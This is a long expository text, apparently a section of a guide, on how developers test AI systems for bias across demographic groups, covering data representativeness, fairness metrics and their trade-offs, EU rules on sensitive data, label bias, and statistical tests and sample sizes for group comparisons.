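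Aviation has gone furthest in making the requirement measurable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data are both complete and representative. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, data are complete if they cover the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the domain. Records of a million ordinary landings could be representative but incomplete if none took place in fog with a strong crosswind.

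To set the target distribution for a condition, Stefani and colleagues start from real-world data if any exist. Failing that, they turn to representative simulations, then to a physically plausible assumption, and finally to expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the condition as undefined. They then compare the target P with the test data Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

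D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

They suggest treating a value below 0.05 as excellent, one between 0.15 and 0.30 as moderate, and one of 0.5 or more as a threat to the claim of representativeness. These bands have no regulatory force.

For the painted parts, the sample with equal numbers of each colour scores 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. This counts as only moderate, even though the tester had a good reason for choosing those proportions. A sample with 90% blue parts and 10% red scores 0.04, which counts as excellent although half the expected red parts are missing. A dataset can therefore score well overall with too few cases in one subgroup, so testers still need to count the cases in each subgroup.

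### Choosing the groups

The first groups to consider are those protected by equal-treatment law, as in the Fraunhofer catalogue. Which of them matter most depends on the use. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners working in 23 countries and traced early fairness concerns to unrepresentative data, labelling problems and gaps in coverage. Practice was inconsistent, and fairness was often a lower priority than meeting deadlines and adding missing features. Listing the groups before testing at least makes it harder for a developer to drop one unnoticed when time runs short.

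A list of protected traits may omit the trait that explains why a system fails. Skin tone may explain errors in a camera-based system better than ethnic origin, because cameras record reflected light and people of the same ethnic origin can have very light or very dark skin. Boufaied and colleagues mention that software for detecting diabetic eye disease has been less accurate for patients with darker skin. For speech recognition, dialect is likely to matter more than nationality, since people from Glasgow and London can share a nationality but sound very different. To find such traits, the developer has to ask what would make an input harder for the system to interpret and who is likely to produce it.

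The FDA's list of subgroups includes location and equipment, which can matter as much as the person. Hiring software may work well for office jobs and badly for manual ones, which is why *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes job categories in its comparisons.

Testing one trait at a time can also hide a gap completely. Suppose a system has the following accuracy on four groups of equal size:

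| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 70% |
| Men | 70% | 90% |

The average is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people, so comparing these four averages would reveal no problem. Yet half the people tested belong to a group that averages 70%. Two sexes, three racial categories and five age bands, as in the Graz tests, already make 30 groups, and some would contain very few faces. The developer therefore has to select the combinations that the risk analysis gives reason to worry about.

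### Groups that nobody labelled

Some groups, such as people with facial paralysis in the Graz tests, have no label in the test data. A developer can look for such groups by searching the test data for clusters of similar cases with unusually many errors.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a method of this kind called Domino. It uses a model trained on images and text to convert each test case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers. It then clusters similar cases that also have the same correct answer and the same kind of prediction. Finally, it searches for a phrase that describes each cluster, so that a person can judge whether the cases have anything in common.

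Researchers tested Domino, a method for finding groups of cases on which a model performs poorly, on 1,235 problems involving photographs, medical images and time series. They knew in advance which cases formed the poorly performing group in each problem. Domino identified the group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A developer who runs such a search and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that no badly served group exists.

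Cluster searches also raise false alarms. Earlier methods often produced clusters with no shared feature that a person could name. Other false alarms occur by chance. If a system is equally accurate everywhere, a developer who examines 40 clusters and flags any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty will flag about two of them. The developer can guard against this by finding the clusters in one half of the data and measuring the system's accuracy on them in the other half, where most of the accidental ones will look normal.

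Searching a dataset cannot find people who are missing from it. To learn about them, the developer has to consult other sources, such as patient organisations or staff who will use the system.

### How labels can hide or create a gap

Once the developer has chosen the groups, someone has to establish who belongs to each. For traits such as ethnic origin or disability, what people say about themselves is usually the best evidence. But some people decline to answer, and job applicants in particular may fear that the employer will use the information against them. If those who decline differ from those who answer, the results will not apply to everyone.

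Developers can use hospital or personnel records instead of asking people again which groups they belong to, though the records may be out of date or use categories too broad for the test. Human annotators can label photographs or recordings according to how a person looks or sounds to them. These labels are suitable for testing whether a camera fails on dark skin, but less suitable for testing discrimination by ethnic origin, which annotators can easily guess wrong.

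The option that takes the least effort is to estimate group membership with another model, as the Graz researchers did when they used FairFace to estimate the demographic make-up of EmoPy's original data. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) presents a method for auditing the make-up of face datasets that needs between 100 and 1,000 manual annotations and tolerates errors in the automatic ones. The method tends to err toward finding that groups are equally represented, so a dataset that passes may still be unbalanced.

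Even fairly accurate group labels can hide much of a large gap in accuracy. Suppose a system correctly reads the faces of 90% of people under 70 and 70% of older people. The test set contains 1,800 younger people and 200 older ones, and an age-estimating model puts 10% of each group in the wrong one, regardless of whether the system read their faces correctly. The group labelled "over 70" then consists of 180 older people and 180 younger ones, so its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy for the group labelled "under 70" stays close to 90%. The developer would report a gap of about ten points instead of twenty.

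Wrong group labels can also create an accuracy gap where none exists, if the labelling model and the tested system fail on the same images. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men and reads 90% of the faces in each group correctly. Poor light causes many of its errors and also leads the labelling model to mistake 50 of the misread women for men. The group labelled "women" then has 950 faces and 50 errors, an accuracy of 94.7%. The group labelled "men" has 1,050 faces and 150 errors, an accuracy of 85.7%, which is nine points lower.

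A developer who relies on inferred labels should have people check a random sample from each group, including cases the system got wrong, and report the labelling errors alongside the results.

### When developers may use sensitive data

Accurate labels often require data such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, which EU data protection law treats as special categories. The law generally forbids organisations to process these categories, so a developer needs an exception to use them in a bias test. Age and sex are not special categories, so only the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

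Article 4a of the AI Act, added in July 2026 to replace an earlier and narrower provision, supplies such an exception. Developers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data to the extent "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting the biases that Article 10 requires them to address. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute page, they must also meet six conditions:

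- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and up-to-date security measures protect them, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
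- The developer's records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

A company testing hiring software would first have to consider whether invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name could reveal the bias. Such CVs might show that the program penalises foreign-sounding names. They would be less useful for finding out whether it undervalues the careers that immigrants actually have, so the company would have a better case for using real data to test for that.

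Deployers of high-risk systems, and developers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may also use special categories of data under these conditions if the bias is likely to cause the kinds of harm named in Article 10. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. This second permission creates no duty to look for bias.

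Two of the conditions could make certification harder. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, would keep sensitive labels from an outside assessor, although notified bodies can otherwise ask for the test data. Because the labels must be deleted after the bias is corrected, a developer who later changes the model may have to collect new ones to repeat the test.

Privacy authorities still have reason to want strict limits. A file recording named people's religion or health can do damage if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the wider exception in principle but wanted it limited, outside high-risk systems, to cases where the possible harm is serious enough. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's proposal had weakened "strictly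 necessary" to "necessary", and the two bodies asked for the stricter wording, which the final text contains.

The wording still leaves much to the developer's judgment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the earlier provision has no guidance on applying the necessity test to fairness work, and that developers might interpret the test to suit themselves. Article 4a adds conditions but no detailed standard for deciding when they are met.

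The main reply to the privacy objection is that failing to detect bias also harms people. The EDPB and EDPS accept that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the test does, since it can affect everyone whose data the system later processes. Removing ethnic origin from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can infer it from a postcode or a school. The reply is convincing when a developer labels a limited test sample and guards it well, but much weaker when a company wants to record every customer's ethnic origin in case it becomes useful.

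## Choosing the measures of performance for each group

Once the groups are fixed, the developer has to decide which performance measures to compare between them. The Graz researchers used accuracy, which can be equal for two groups that the system treats very differently.

Suppose a program screens people for a disease and flags those who seem ill. The developer tests it on 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 200 people in each group are ill. The first four rows of the table form a confusion matrix, which counts people by whether the program flagged them and whether they are ill. The other rows follow from those four counts.

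| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 190 | 100 |
| Ill but cleared (false negatives) | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 110 | 20 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives) | 690 | 780 |
| Accuracy: correct answers ÷ everyone | 88% | 88% |
| False negative rate (FNR): ill but cleared ÷ all ill | 5% | 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR): healthy but flagged ÷ all healthy | 13.75% | 2.5% |
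| Positive predictive value (PPV): ill and flagged ÷ all flagged | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Selection rate: all flagged ÷ everyone | 30% | 12% |

The program makes 120 mistakes in each group, mostly false alarms in group A and mostly missed cases in group B. It misses half of the ill people in group B but only one in twenty in group A, where it raises more than five times as many false alarms. If the disease is deadly and a false alarm leads only to a blood test, group B is much worse off. If the developer reports the four counts for each group, anyone can calculate all five measures, which they couldn't do from the accuracy figures alone.

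### Floors, differences and ratios

After picking a measure, the developer needs a rule for what counts as good enough. The rule can set a floor that every group must reach, or it can limit the gap between groups, either with a maximum difference or a minimum ratio. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives both limits for selection rates, but they work for any measure. A system can pass one of these rules and fail another. The table applies a floor of 60%, a maximum difference of five percentage points and a minimum ratio of 0.8 to the accuracy of the rebuilt EmoPy and of an invented system.

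| Accuracy in the two groups | Floor of 60% | Difference of 5 points or less | Ratio of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoPy, best and worst results by race: nearly 70% and 62% | Met | Missed | Met (0.89) |
| EmoPy, under 70 and over 70: above 68% and 45.61% | Missed | Missed | Missed (0.67) |
| Invented system: 56% and 55% | Missed | Met | Met (0.98) |

The invented system satisfies both limits on the gap because it is almost equally bad for everyone. A developer can also satisfy them by making results worse for the better-served group, which helps nobody. A floor rules that out, but on its own it would accept a system that is right 99% of the time for one group and 61% for another. For high-stakes uses, it therefore makes sense to require both a floor for every group and a limit on the gap.

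Differences and ratios diverge most when the rates are low. If an employer invites 3% of male applicants and 2% of female applicants to interview, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.67. Ratios also depend on which outcome the developer counts. If an employer accepts 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89, but the employer rejects women at twice the rate of men.

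### The four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). An employer whose test produces a ratio below four-fifths can still defend the test by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

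The 0.8 rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on invented profiles, one hiring agent selected 50% of applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The ratio of these rates was 0.774, the only one of 34 results below 0.8. *AgentFairBench* warns that the ratio alone ignores sampling error and so easily falls below 0.8 in small tests. The number of cases a developer needs is calculated separately.

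Pooling results from different jobs can hide adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about four million applications screened by pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.62% of the positions that could be tested individually showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant. These positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The true extent may be larger, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the study excluded positions where too few applicants had one recorded.

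Pooling the stages of a selection process causes a similar problem. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant gap. But at the shortlisting stage for mid-salary jobs, the ratio between the sexes was 0.786. Under the US guidelines, agencies usually don't examine the separate steps if the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, so a gap like this could escape notice. A developer whose software handles only shortlisting should therefore report results for that step.

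The rule may not remain federal policy for long. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law on disparate impact, including these guidelines, is unconstitutional. Disparate impact is the disadvantage a group suffers from a practice that looks neutral. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department's opinion did not change the statute, and private claimants can still sue, as a lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Employers who face private lawsuits therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio.

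### Why the criteria conflict

In the screening example, 20% of each group was ill, so a better program could in principle have given both groups the same results on every measure. This is generally impossible when the base rates differ between groups.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people who have the condition, and the system finds pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which follows from the definition of PPV. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the condition gives the false positive rate:

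FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs and so must the FPR. Suppose that in both groups 80% of flags are correct (PPV = 0.8) and the system misses 30% of true cases (FNR = 0.3):

- with a base rate of 0.5, FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%
- with a base rate of 0.2, FPR = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 4.4%

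A person without the condition is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group where the condition is more common.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Black defendants also had a lower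 FNR, which widened the gap.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means that a score means the same in each group. For example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out positive in every group. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who turn out negative do too. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof also applies to a judge or doctor who estimates the probabilities.

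The theorems leave a developer free to equalise some of the measures. Suppose a system has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, with the same base rates as before:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 22% |

If this system chose people for interviews, every qualified applicant would have a 70% chance of being selected, regardless of group. Yet the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.55, far below the four-fifths threshold. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also covers this conflict. When base rates differ between groups, a system can have equal error rates and equal selection rates only if its scores don't separate the people who have the condition from those who don't.

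It may still be possible to keep the gaps small in all the measures at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed groups to differ by up to five points in FPR, FNR and PPV. Many combinations of values then met all three limits, even when base rates were up to 20 points apart. Results on real data were mixed. For one Ukrainian school exam, the outcome to be predicted occurred among 4.26% of female and 10.66% of male students, and the researchers found no selection of students that met the limits. Their search also used the true outcomes, which a developer won't have when the system is running, so it can show that a fair selection exists but not that a model could find it.

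A developer can also equalise error rates after training by using a different cut-off score for each group, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. This can be unlawful. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

The theorems also do not explain every gap. In the first table, the groups had equal base rates, but the program still missed ten times as many ill people in one group. A developer who attributes a gap to base rates can check this with the equation. In the example with a PPV of 0.8, the group with a base rate of 0.2 should have an FPR of 4.4%. If tests show 9%, the system is also less accurate for that group for some reason other than base rates, and the developer should look for it.

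### What an error costs the person

When the measures conflict, the developer has to decide which one to protect. The choice depends on what happens to people after a mistake, and the same label can lead to a penalty in one setting and a benefit in another. Chouldechova points out that a high-risk rating can bring a defendant a stricter sentence, and that some programmes use such ratings to decide who gets help.

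**Screening.** A missed disease can go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to a second examination. Low false negative rates that are equal across groups therefore matter most. False positive rates matter more if the follow-up is itself dangerous, such as surgery.

**Policing.** A false positive can mean that police stop or detain an innocent person, so the false positive rate should come first. Predictive value also matters, because wanted people are rare. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist, a face recognition system with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms for every wanted person who walks past. If police put most of their cameras in one neighbourhood, its residents will face more wrongful stops even if the system's error rates are the same for every group.

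**Lending.** Refusing someone who would have repaid can keep that person from buying a home or starting a business, so a developer should compare how often this happens in each group. This error is a false positive if the system predicts default and a false negative if it predicts repayment, and the developer should state which outcome the system predicts. Approving someone who can't repay also harms the borrower, through debt and a damaged credit record, so the evidence should include the default rate among approved applicants.

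**Hiring.** Qualified applicants lose most when a system wrongly rejects them. Employers can't measure this error directly because they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. They can measure selection rates, which is one reason the law uses those rates. But equal rates can conceal unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out in the overall rate.

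### The case against letting the developer choose

There are good reasons not to let the developer alone choose the measure, even though it knows the system best and no legislator could pick one measure for every use. As with thresholds, a company that chooses after testing can pick the measure on which its system looks fair. Northpointe defended COMPAS on predictive value, which matters to a court relying on the score, but a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Poor performance on either measure usually does not harm the developer.

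Developers may also lack the knowledge to choose these measures. Boufaied and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed tended at first to confuse fairness with accuracy. The practitioners also complained that definitions were unclear and that they had little support in choosing metrics.

Moving the choice to standards bodies only partly solves the problem. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act hands difficult value judgements about bias to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. These organisations arguably lack the legitimacy to make those judgements, and their members may never agree. The European Commission has told the organisations to bring in experts on fundamental rights, which should help but doesn't give the people affected a vote.

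A reasonable compromise is for the developer to propose the measures before testing, explain whom each kind of error harms, and consult deployers and representatives of the affected groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) recommends documenting the choices behind a group-by-group evaluation, because some of those choices affect the results. Publishing each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would let outsiders apply a different measure if they disagree with the developer's choice.

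### When the recorded answers are wrong

All these measures compare the system's output with a recorded answer, called the label. If the label is wrong more often for one group, a biased system can pass every test.

The classic case comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan. American health systems were using a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

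A comparison of error rates would not necessarily have revealed this, since the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups need extra care. All 200 in group A have high costs, but only 120 in group B do. A program that predicts high costs perfectly has a false negative rate of zero in both groups when the developer tests it against costs, but it misses 40% of the people in group B who need extra care.

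The researchers worked with the program's maker on a version that also predicted health, which greatly reduced the disparity. In a 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and others advised health organisations to write down what a score should predict and compare that with what it actually predicts. A 2024 US federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by their decision tools.

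COMPAS has a similar weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Part of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% could therefore come from policing. If so, a developer who used those rates to justify unequal false positives would be relying on figures biased by policing.

Developers can check for this fault by comparing the label with a better measure of the outcome on a smaller sample. For the health program, doctors could assess a few hundred patients from each group.

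### When a gap between groups misleads

Even with correct labels, a performance gap between groups can come from differences between the groups rather than a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups that differ, for example in how common or severe a disease is.

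Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90% of clear cases and 60% of unclear ones, whatever the patient's group. If 80% of group A's cases are clear but only 40% of group B's are, its accuracy is 84% for group A and 72% for group B. The gap is 12 points, even though the program is equally accurate for both groups on the same kind of case.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The developer calculates performance for the whole population, weighted so that its mix of cases matches the group's, and compares this with the group's own performance. In the example, the whole population weighted to group B's mix also scores 72%, so the mix of cases accounts for the gap. If a gap had remained, the developer would have to look for another difference between the groups. The researchers advise choosing what to control for based on what is known about how the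 data arose.

A test of the method on US census data compared people by race and ethnicity. When a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the input data explained much of the gap between groups. These differences explained less of the gap when a model predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and giving that model each person's race and ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly all groups.

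The controlled comparison can't distinguish cases that are hard in themselves from cases that are hard only because the model is poor, a serious limit that the researchers acknowledge. If group B's cases were unclear to the program because its training data contained few like them, the gap would still disappear in the comparison. Even when the gap is fully explained, patients in group B still receive more wrong diagnoses. An explanation helps the developer decide what to fix, but it shouldn't lower the minimum performance required for every group.

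Selection can also mislead, because a lender knows who repaid only among the people who received loans, and a hospital has records only of those who came. If entry into the data depended only on the information the model uses or on group membership, the best model that takes both into account remains valid for the whole population. If entry also depended on the outcome, the predictions can be wrong for people outside the data. The developer can't detect this by testing without knowing or assuming how the selection worked.

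To find out whether applicants it normally refuses would repay, a lender could approve a random sample of them and record who does. This costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't manage, so the sample and the loans would have to be small. Without such data, the developer should state that the results apply only to people like those who were approved.

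## How many test cases a claim about a group needs

Every error rate is an estimate based on the people who happened to be tested. If a system is right for 18 of 20 people in a group, it scores 90%, but one more mistake would have lowered the score to 85%. A developer who claims that a system meets a minimum score for a group therefore has to show that the result is unlikely to be luck.

### Testing against a minimum

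The usual method is to assume that the system does no better than its minimum, then check whether the test results make that assumption hard to believe. Schweighofer and colleagues use a minimum accuracy of 90% as an example. The tester assumes that the system's true accuracy across its application domain is only 90%, and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that such a system would score at least as well as this one did. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the assumption and accepts that the system exceeds the minimum.

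Suppose the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time (p = 0.117), so the result isn't good enough. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, the score is still 94%, but a 90% system would match it only 3.2% of the time (p = 0.032), and the system passes. The same calculation gives the lowest passing score for other test sizes:

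| Test cases | Fewest right answers to pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 100 | 96 | 96% |
| 200 | 188 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 916 | 91.6% |

A good system can easily fail a small test. One with a true accuracy of 94% would pass a 100-case test only about 28% of the time. The chance that a system above the minimum passes is called the test's power. Developers commonly aim for 80% power, which would take roughly 300 cases here. Failing therefore means only that the developer hasn't yet shown that the system is above the minimum, not that it is below.

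In the emotion recognition case, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports an accuracy of 45.61% for people over 70 but doesn't give the size of the group. The smallest group that could produce that score is 57 faces, for which the 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 33% to 58%. Even the top of that range is below the researchers' overall minimum of 60%, so the uncertainty hardly affects the verdict. A larger group with the same score would narrow the range, to between 37% and 55% for 114 faces. If an improved model had a true accuracy of 68% for older faces, a test would need about 225 of them for an 80% chance of showing that the model exceeds 60%.

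These figures assume that each test case is a different person. The Graz dataset contains eleven versions of each photograph, so if altered versions count as test images, 57 images could come from as few as six photographs. The model will tend to get all the versions of one face right or all of them wrong, which makes the uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Hospital data have the same problem. An audit described in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculated error rates for two racial groups from 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from 38 and 24 patients.

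### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A small test can miss a large gap between two groups, yet developers often conclude that a system is fair because they found no statistically significant difference. Suppose a system is right for 90 out of 100 people in one group and 82 out of 100 in another. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 18 points.

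Smaller tests are more likely to miss a real gap between groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a 15-point gap in their data and checked how often a statistical test found it. The test found the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the disadvantaged group, and in about 95% with 120. Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant, a limit that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates for different group sizes. For example, if a program refuses 40% of all applicants, it would refuse everyone in a group of three 6.4% of the time by chance. That is above the 5% significance threshold, so even a 100% refusal rate in that group would not be significant.

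A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall, and then has to show that the real shortfall is smaller. If the margin is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the shortfall has to lie below 5. The 90% and 82% results fail because the interval reaches 18. An equivalence test also requires the interval to stay within the margin in the other direction, so that neither group does much better than the other.

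Drug regulators have long used equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug acts like the original. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose these tests for insurers and lenders, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. With 100 people per group, the verdict in the example above would be insufficient information. With 2,000 per group and the same two scores, the interval would run from 5.9 to 10.1 points and the system would fail.

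When a result is close to the pass-fail limit, small technical choices can change the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* also compares audits of the same models under different numerical settings for running them. The settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the 5-point limit, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. An auditor who sees only "pass" can't tell whether the interval included the limit, so the developer should report the interval too.

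The formula for the interval also has to suit the data. Huang and Hooker tested the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination, in which a factor such as location stands in for race. The standard method compares two statistical models of the same prices as if they were independent, which exaggerates the uncertainty. It flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 showed a statistically significant effect, and for 16 the effect also exceeded the threshold. The data covered postal areas rather than individual customers, and the researchers had to estimate race, so they present the results as an illustration, not an audit of any insurer.

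### Choosing the margin

According to *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017), choosing the margin is the hardest and most important step in a non-inferiority or equivalence test. A wide margin lets almost any system pass. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number.

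A margin borrowed from another field can be badly wrong. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, use the four-fifths rule for their calculations but warn against copying it. If a program finds 95 out of 100 cancers in one group and 76 out of 100 in another, the ratio of 0.8 meets the rule, but few doctors would accept 19 more missed cancers. Watson and colleagues suggest first deciding how many extra missed cases would be tolerable. If that number is five, the program must find at least 90 of the 100 cancers in the second group, a minimum ratio of about 0.95.

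When a test compares groups by ratio, the number of people it needs depends on whether the developer counts the cases a program finds or the cases it misses. If the program finds 75% of true cases in one group, a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 allows it to find 60% to 94% in the other. It misses 25% of cases in the first group, and the same limits allow it to miss only 20% to 31% in the other. In one calculation by Watson and colleagues, the test needed about 1,200 people when it compared cases found and about 11,100 when it compared cases missed. A developer could therefore make the test far easier just by reporting sensitivity (the share of true cases found) instead of the false negative rate (the share missed).

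The health technology company Anterior published an equivalence test of its own software in March 2026. The software helps American health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment before a patient receives it. It either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, using a margin of 5 points:

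| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | over 99% |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | over 99% |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 51% |

All three intervals lie within the margin. But when the company adjusted the racial comparison for the type of treatment and one other trait at a time, the interval extended slightly beyond 5 points. Selvaraj and colleagues candidly called the result for race inconclusive, even though the unadjusted interval was within the margin. They had race on record for only 13% of cases and had to combine everyone who wasn't white into one group.

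The margin itself is harder to defend. The software's error rate is about 6%, so a group with a rate of 10%, more than one and a half times as high, could still count as equivalent. A margin of one or two percentage points would have been more convincing, and the comparisons by sex and age would still have met a two-point margin.

### Finding enough people

A developer can calculate the number of cases before collecting any. To estimate a rate p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, the approximate number is:

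n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of about 90%, measured to within 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 people. Measuring it to within 2.5 points would take four times as many. All of them must have the condition, because results from people without it don't show how often the system misses cases.

If the group makes up 10% of the population and 5% of its members have the condition, only one person in 200 is a group member with the condition. A simple random sample would then need about 28,000 people to include 139 such people. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from a study of acute kidney injury, where a standard formula gave a minimum of 511 patients for building the model. A random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, most of them without the injury.

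Comparing two groups usually takes more people than measuring one. If a system is truly right for 90% of both groups, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin needs about 445 people in each group for 80% power. If it is right for only 88% of the second group, the test needs about 1,340 people in each, because the developer then has to distinguish a real gap of two points from one of five.

Watson and colleagues calculated how many people a test would need in total to show that sensitivity is equivalent in two groups. They assumed a true sensitivity of 75% in both, a ratio margin of 0.80 to 1.25 and 80% power:

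| Smaller group's share | Base rate | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 900 |
| 25% | 25% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 25% | 2,600 |
| 25% | 10% | 3,100 |
| 25% | 1% | 30,700 |

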